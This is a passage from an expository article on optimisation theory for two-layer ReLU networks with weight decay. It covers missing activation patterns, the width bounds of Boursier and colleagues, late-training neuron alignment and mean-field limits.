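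In the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, targets 2 and 1, no biases and λ = 0.5, if every neuron starts with a positive input weight, none is on for the input −1, so that data point contributes nothing to the gradient. Training can then reach an objective of 1.375, the minimum of the programme restricted to the one available pattern. The full programme also includes the other pattern and has a minimum of 1.25. The difference between the objective at a stationary point and the global minimum is always the difference between the minima of the restricted and full programmes.

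Wang and colleagues also proved that at a stationary point, all neurons with the same pattern and output sign point in the same direction. Such neurons can turn towards each other without changing the training predictions. This lowers the penalty, by the same triangle inequality as before, so training cannot stop until they are aligned. Weight decay reduces the effective width, the number of distinct neuron directions, even when training doesn't reach the global minimum.

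We can use the dual constraint to check whether a stationary point is a global minimum. For a fixed number of inputs, this takes time polynomial in n. Wang and colleagues tried gradient descent on three training points with two inputs each, where a single neuron is optimal. In both of their runs, the five neurons lined up with the optimal one.

### Why a downhill path is not enough

Wang and colleagues showed that if the network has at least n + 1 + m* neurons, then from any setting of the weights there is a path to a global minimum along which the objective never rises. Any local minimum that is strictly lower than all nearby points is therefore global. Without weight decay, n neurons are enough.

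However, the path can include flat stretches, along which the gradient does not push the weights. In the example where every input weight is positive, we can move all the strength to one neuron without changing the objective. This leaves the other neurons at zero, so we can point one of them in the negative direction and let it grow. The objective falls only when that neuron grows. Gradient descent stays where it is because the objective has no slope along the first move. Similarly, the paths that connect the optimal networks when the width is large enough do not show that training reaches an optimum.

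### The chance of missing a pattern

More neurons make it less likely that a pattern is missing from the start. Suppose the neurons in the two-point example start with random signs and with |a_j| = |w_j|. Gradient flow then never changes the sign of an input or output weight. Two neurons can represent the global minimum if one has a positive input weight, the other has a negative input weight, and both have positive output weights. Training can reach this minimum only if the network starts with at least one neuron of each kind. Each neuron has a one in four chance of being the first kind and the same chance of being the second. The probability of starting with both kinds is 12.5 percent with two neurons, 56 percent with five, 89 percent with ten and over 99 percent with 20, so training needs about 20 neurons to find the minimum reliably.

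Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to any dataset, for networks without biases, in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*. They divided the space of weights into activation regions, within which every neuron keeps the same activation pattern and output sign. They proved that for every positive λ, if m is at least of order min(n^d, 2^n) log(n/ε), then all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum and no spurious local minimum.

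The proof uses the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random coupons a collector must draw to get a particular set. Here each neuron is a coupon, labelled with its pattern and output sign. If K labels are possible, choosing a region at random means drawing m coupons from K kinds. Some optimal network has at most n active neurons, so at most n kinds of coupon are needed. If the region has all of them, it contains that network, and any local minimum within the region must be as good. The probability of missing a particular kind is (1 − 1/K)^m, which is at most e^(−m/K). The probability of missing any of the n kinds is therefore at most n e^(−m/K), which falls to ε when

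m = K ln(n/ε)

For inputs with no special alignment, K is 4 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, i), twice the number of activation patterns. The table uses this formula for 100 training examples and ε = 0.01.

| Inputs | Kinds of neuron, K | Width that is enough for 99% of regions | Neurons that can represent an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | about 3,700 | at most 100 |
| 5 | 16 million | 145 million | at most 100 |
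| 10 | 8 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^13 | at most 100 |

Without weight decay, far fewer neurons are enough to avoid most bad regions. Boursier and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Karhadkar and others that a width of order n/d leaves spurious minima in only a small fraction of regions. For 100 examples and ten inputs, n/d is 10. Whether most regions also contain a global minimum at this width is known only for networks with a single input. The widths differ so much because every network that fits the data is a global minimum without a penalty, whereas with weight decay only the few with the best trade-off between fit and norm are, and these need particular patterns.

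Boursier and colleagues tested the theorem on random data labelled by a network of ten neurons. For each width they drew 100 regions at random and used a convex solver to find the best network in each. Few regions contained a global minimum until the width reached about K, and beyond that nearly all did. This does not mean that training usually fails in narrower networks, because at most about a tenth of the regions contained a spurious local minimum. Many contained no minimum of any kind, and training can cross such a region and continue downhill in the next one.

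The theorem counts all regions equally, regardless of size, but random starting weights are more likely to fall in large regions. Boursier and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with regions sampled by drawing Gaussian weights. The results were similar, though somewhat better at moderate widths for some data.

### Data that need exponential width

For some data, gradient training needs an enormous width to find the optimal network. Suppose the training inputs are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Fitting four examples with target 1 takes a total strength of 4 if each has its own neuron, but only 2 if a single neuron is on for all four. In general, if λ is not too large, the optimal network uses one direction for the examples with positive labels and another for those with negative labels, so two neurons can represent it.

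Training can find the first direction only if some neuron with a positive output weight is initially active on every positively labelled example. The gradient moves a neuron's input weights only along the inputs of examples on which it is active. Because the inputs are orthogonal to each other, these updates can never activate a neuron on an example where it starts inactive. A random neuron is active on each example with probability 1/2, so it is active on all of k given examples with probability 2^(−k).

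Let n* be the number of positive labels or the number of negative labels, whichever is larger. Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a network of m neurons reaches a global minimum with probability at most m/2^(n*). The bound holds whether the starting weights are large or small, as long as every direction is equally likely. With 20 positive and 20 negative labels, a network of 10,000 neurons has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching a global minimum. Fitting the labels is much easier, and Boursier and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, without weight decay, a width of order log n is enough for gradient flow to fit orthogonal data exactly.

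The resulting network may still be close to optimal. Suppose each of the 20 positive examples has a target of 1. One neuron that is on for all of them needs a strength of √20, or about 4.47. If the available neurons are each on for 16 of the examples and cover them evenly, they need a total strength of 20/√16 = 5, which is 12 percent more. About 30 of the 10,000 neurons would have a positive output weight and be on for at least 16 of the 20. Boursier and colleagues leave open how much the trained network's norm exceeds the minimum in general, but they expect the excess to be small and the network to generalise well.

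Orthogonal data are an extreme case. In the experiments on such data, almost every region without a global minimum contained a spurious local minimum, so training could not leave those regions. When inputs overlap, learning from one example can switch a neuron on for another, so neurons can acquire activation patterns they did not start with.

### When the starting weights are small

Even an arbitrarily wide network can miss the global minimum if its weights start close to zero. Boursier and colleagues proved this for a family of datasets with as many examples as the network has inputs (three or more). Every label is positive and equals v·x, where v is a fixed vector of length 1, so a single neuron with direction v and strength 1 fits all the data.

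That neuron does not have the smallest norm. For the exact input positions used to build the family, three neurons with different directions can fit the same labels with a total strength of about 0.991. One has a strength of 0.915. The other two have a strength of 0.038 each, and each corrects the prediction for one example.

Gradient flow from small weights finds the single neuron anyway. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, so its errors nearly equal the labels. Every neuron responds to the same errors and either turns towards one common direction or switches off for all the examples. The remaining neurons then grow together until they fit the data. By the time weight decay has a noticeable effect, they all have the same pattern, and the restricted programme for that pattern is already at its minimum. Boursier and colleagues proved that, if the starting weights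 are small enough and λ is small compared with them, this happens with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, so extra width makes it more likely.

The solution is about 1 percent worse than the optimum by the measure that weight decay uses, but it is sparser and recovers the rule that produced the labels. If some neurons have shrunk to zero, the end point is usually a saddle point rather than a local minimum, so a small push in the right direction could let training continue. The theorem describes gradient flow, which has no such pushes.

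In experiments with 100 neurons and five inputs, the neurons settled on one direction when the starting weights were small, and on three, with the same patterns as the global minimum, when they were large. The networks with large starting weights fitted the data after about 1,000 steps, but their neurons' directions began to merge only after several million. This delay is consistent with the strength of the weight decay, which in these experiments would take about 5 million steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e (about 2.7) if nothing opposed it.

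### From a large start, networks fit, shrink and align

Xu and colleagues followed the same process in detail for networks with one input and penalised biases. They trained 200 neurons on four points, at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The noiseless labels came from a function that is flat between −1/3 and 1/3 and rises with slope 0.2 on either side. The starting weights were large enough to put the network in the kernel regime. They then ran full-batch gradient descent for 80,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

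The network first fits the data while its neurons barely turn. The training loss reached its minimum after 447 steps, when the directions were still widely scattered. The fit is never perfect, because weight decay keeps pulling the predictions towards zero and the gradient keeps pushing them back. Let K now be the strength of that push, meaning how fast gradient descent corrects an error of a given size. For a single example with label y, the two forces balance when the remaining error is

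λy/(K + λ)

If K is 50 times λ, about 2 percent of the label remains unfitted.

In the next stage, the remaining errors produce gradients too small to offset weight decay, so every weight shrinks roughly as e^(−λt). K depends on the squares of the weights, so it falls as e^(−2λt). The errors grow at the same rate, because halving K almost doubles them. Even weak weight decay therefore ends the kernel regime, after a time of order 1/λ.

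Shrinking stops when the errors have grown enough to offset weight decay for some of the neurons. A neuron's size stays steady when its correlation with the errors balances weight decay, and the dual problem sets the same condition for the neurons of an optimal network. In this run, the strengths levelled off after about 16,000 steps.

The surviving neurons then align, each turning towards a nearby peak in the correlation if its output weight is positive, or towards a trough if it is negative. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any given errors, the correlation has at most 4n peaks and troughs in total, apart from degenerate cases. They also proved that the angles between neurons near the same peak shrink exponentially. At their settings the rate is about 1 part in 10,000 per step, so the angles should shrink about 600-fold over the last 64,000 steps. By the end, almost all the strength was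 in two tight groups of neurons. Neurons that were off for all four examples received no gradient, so they never turned and shrank towards zero.

The test error, measured on 10,000 points between −1 and 1, fell long after the network had fitted the training data, a delay known as grokking. The task favours weight decay because the function that produced the labels is the minimum-norm interpolant of the four training points. Its norm is about 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the V-shaped function 0.2|x| − 1/15, which also fits them. Reducing the norm therefore moves the network towards the right answer. With a different target, the late stages of training could just as well move it away.

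With the same large starting weights but no weight decay, the network fitted the data just as quickly, but its neurons never aligned. With small starting weights and no weight decay, the neurons also formed two main groups, but the network took longer to fit the data. Weight decay can therefore produce alignment that would otherwise require small starting weights. For three targets that were more complicated, the neurons again aligned late in training, but they formed more groups than necessary.

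The theorems about the late stages of training assume that no neuron changes its activation pattern and that each neuron's input and output weights are already balanced. They explain how neurons align within their existing patterns, but don't guarantee that these patterns include the ones required for a global minimum.

### Training with infinitely many neurons

An infinitely wide network can have neurons in every direction, so no pattern is missing at the start. To study this limit, theorists divide the output by the width m and keep the size of the starting weights the same at every width. As m grows, the neurons behave like a continuous cloud that moves during training. In this mean-field regime, unlike in the kernel regime, the neurons can move far from where they start.

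The dual problem suggests why such a network should reach a global minimum. If a network is not optimal and more neurons would help, some direction has a correlation c with the errors that is greater than λ. A balanced neuron of strength s pointing that way, with a positive output weight, changes at the rate

2s(c − λ)

and so grows exponentially. If the cloud has neurons in every direction, some of them are close to this one and grow too, so training cannot have stopped.

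Chizat and Bach, among others, proved convergence theorems based on this idea in 2018. Boursier and colleagues point out that such guarantees rely on strong assumptions, such as smooth activation functions and infinite width. The ReLU is not smooth, and a neuron that switches off for every example stops learning. Boursier and colleagues also cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can end at a spurious minimum of the unpenalised loss if the starting weights are small enough. For finite networks, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) that gradient descent with weight decay gets close to a perfect fit, but they too assume smooth layers.

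Adding random noise to each training step removes the dependence on the starting weights. The noise keeps spreading the cloud out, so no direction stays empty. In the limit of infinite width, the cloud settles into a single final distribution, which minimises

½ (mean squared error) + (λ/2)(average squared weights) − (entropy)/β

Entropy measures how spread out the cloud is, and 1/β is the noise level. When the noise is weak, the last term hardly matters, and the cloud comes close to minimising the weight decay objective. The existing theorem covers only bounded, smooth neurons, so the ReLU has to be treated as a limit of such neurons. The theorem also takes the width to infinity before the training time, so it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be for a long training run.

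### Few directions, but not necessarily good predictions

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, used this theory to find out what remains of the cloud as the noise goes to zero. They proved that the input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways in which a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. The infinitely wide network therefore computes the same function as a finite one, for any positive λ. (The theorem describes every limit that the cloud can approach, but whether it approaches just one is an open question.)

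The reason is again the balance between correlation and weight decay. Consider a neuron whose input weights and bias form a vector of length r, and let c be the correlation of that direction with the errors. With the best output weight for these inputs, the neuron contributes

(λr²/2)(1 − c²/λ²)

to the quantity that training minimises. If c is between −λ and λ, this is lowest at r = 0, so the neuron shrinks to zero once there is no noise to keep it moving. Only directions where c reaches λ or −λ survive. Each split gives two activation patterns, depending on which group is on, and no two surviving directions share a pattern. None has the pattern that is off for every example, which leaves at most 2P − 1.

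For n points with d inputs, P is at most C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d). Liang and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 neurons on nine points with two inputs, for which the sum is 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 and the limit is therefore 73 directions. After 2 million steps of SGD with λ = 0.01, the neurons with non-negligible weights had formed a few groups, each less than 0.05 degrees across. This agrees with the theorem but is only a weak test of it, because the run had no added noise and its starting weights were about 0.001, small enough that the neurons might have aligned early in training anyway.

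The bound is also loose. Nine neurons are enough for a global minimum on nine points, far fewer than 73. With 100 points and ten inputs, the bound is about 3.5 × 10^13 directions. Liang and colleagues suspect from their experiments that the bound can be improved.

They warn that few directions do not by themselves ensure good predictions. Their limit on the number of directions grows with the number of training examples, and a function with only a few folds can still be extremely steep. A bound on steepness is more useful for generalisation, and here the strength of weight decay does matter. They proved that the slope of the learned function is at most

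2(d + 2) + (2/λ) × (average squared label)

For two inputs, λ = 0.01 and an average squared label of 1, this allows a slope of up to 208. Raising λ to 0.1 lowers the limit to 28 but doesn't change the limit on the number of directions.
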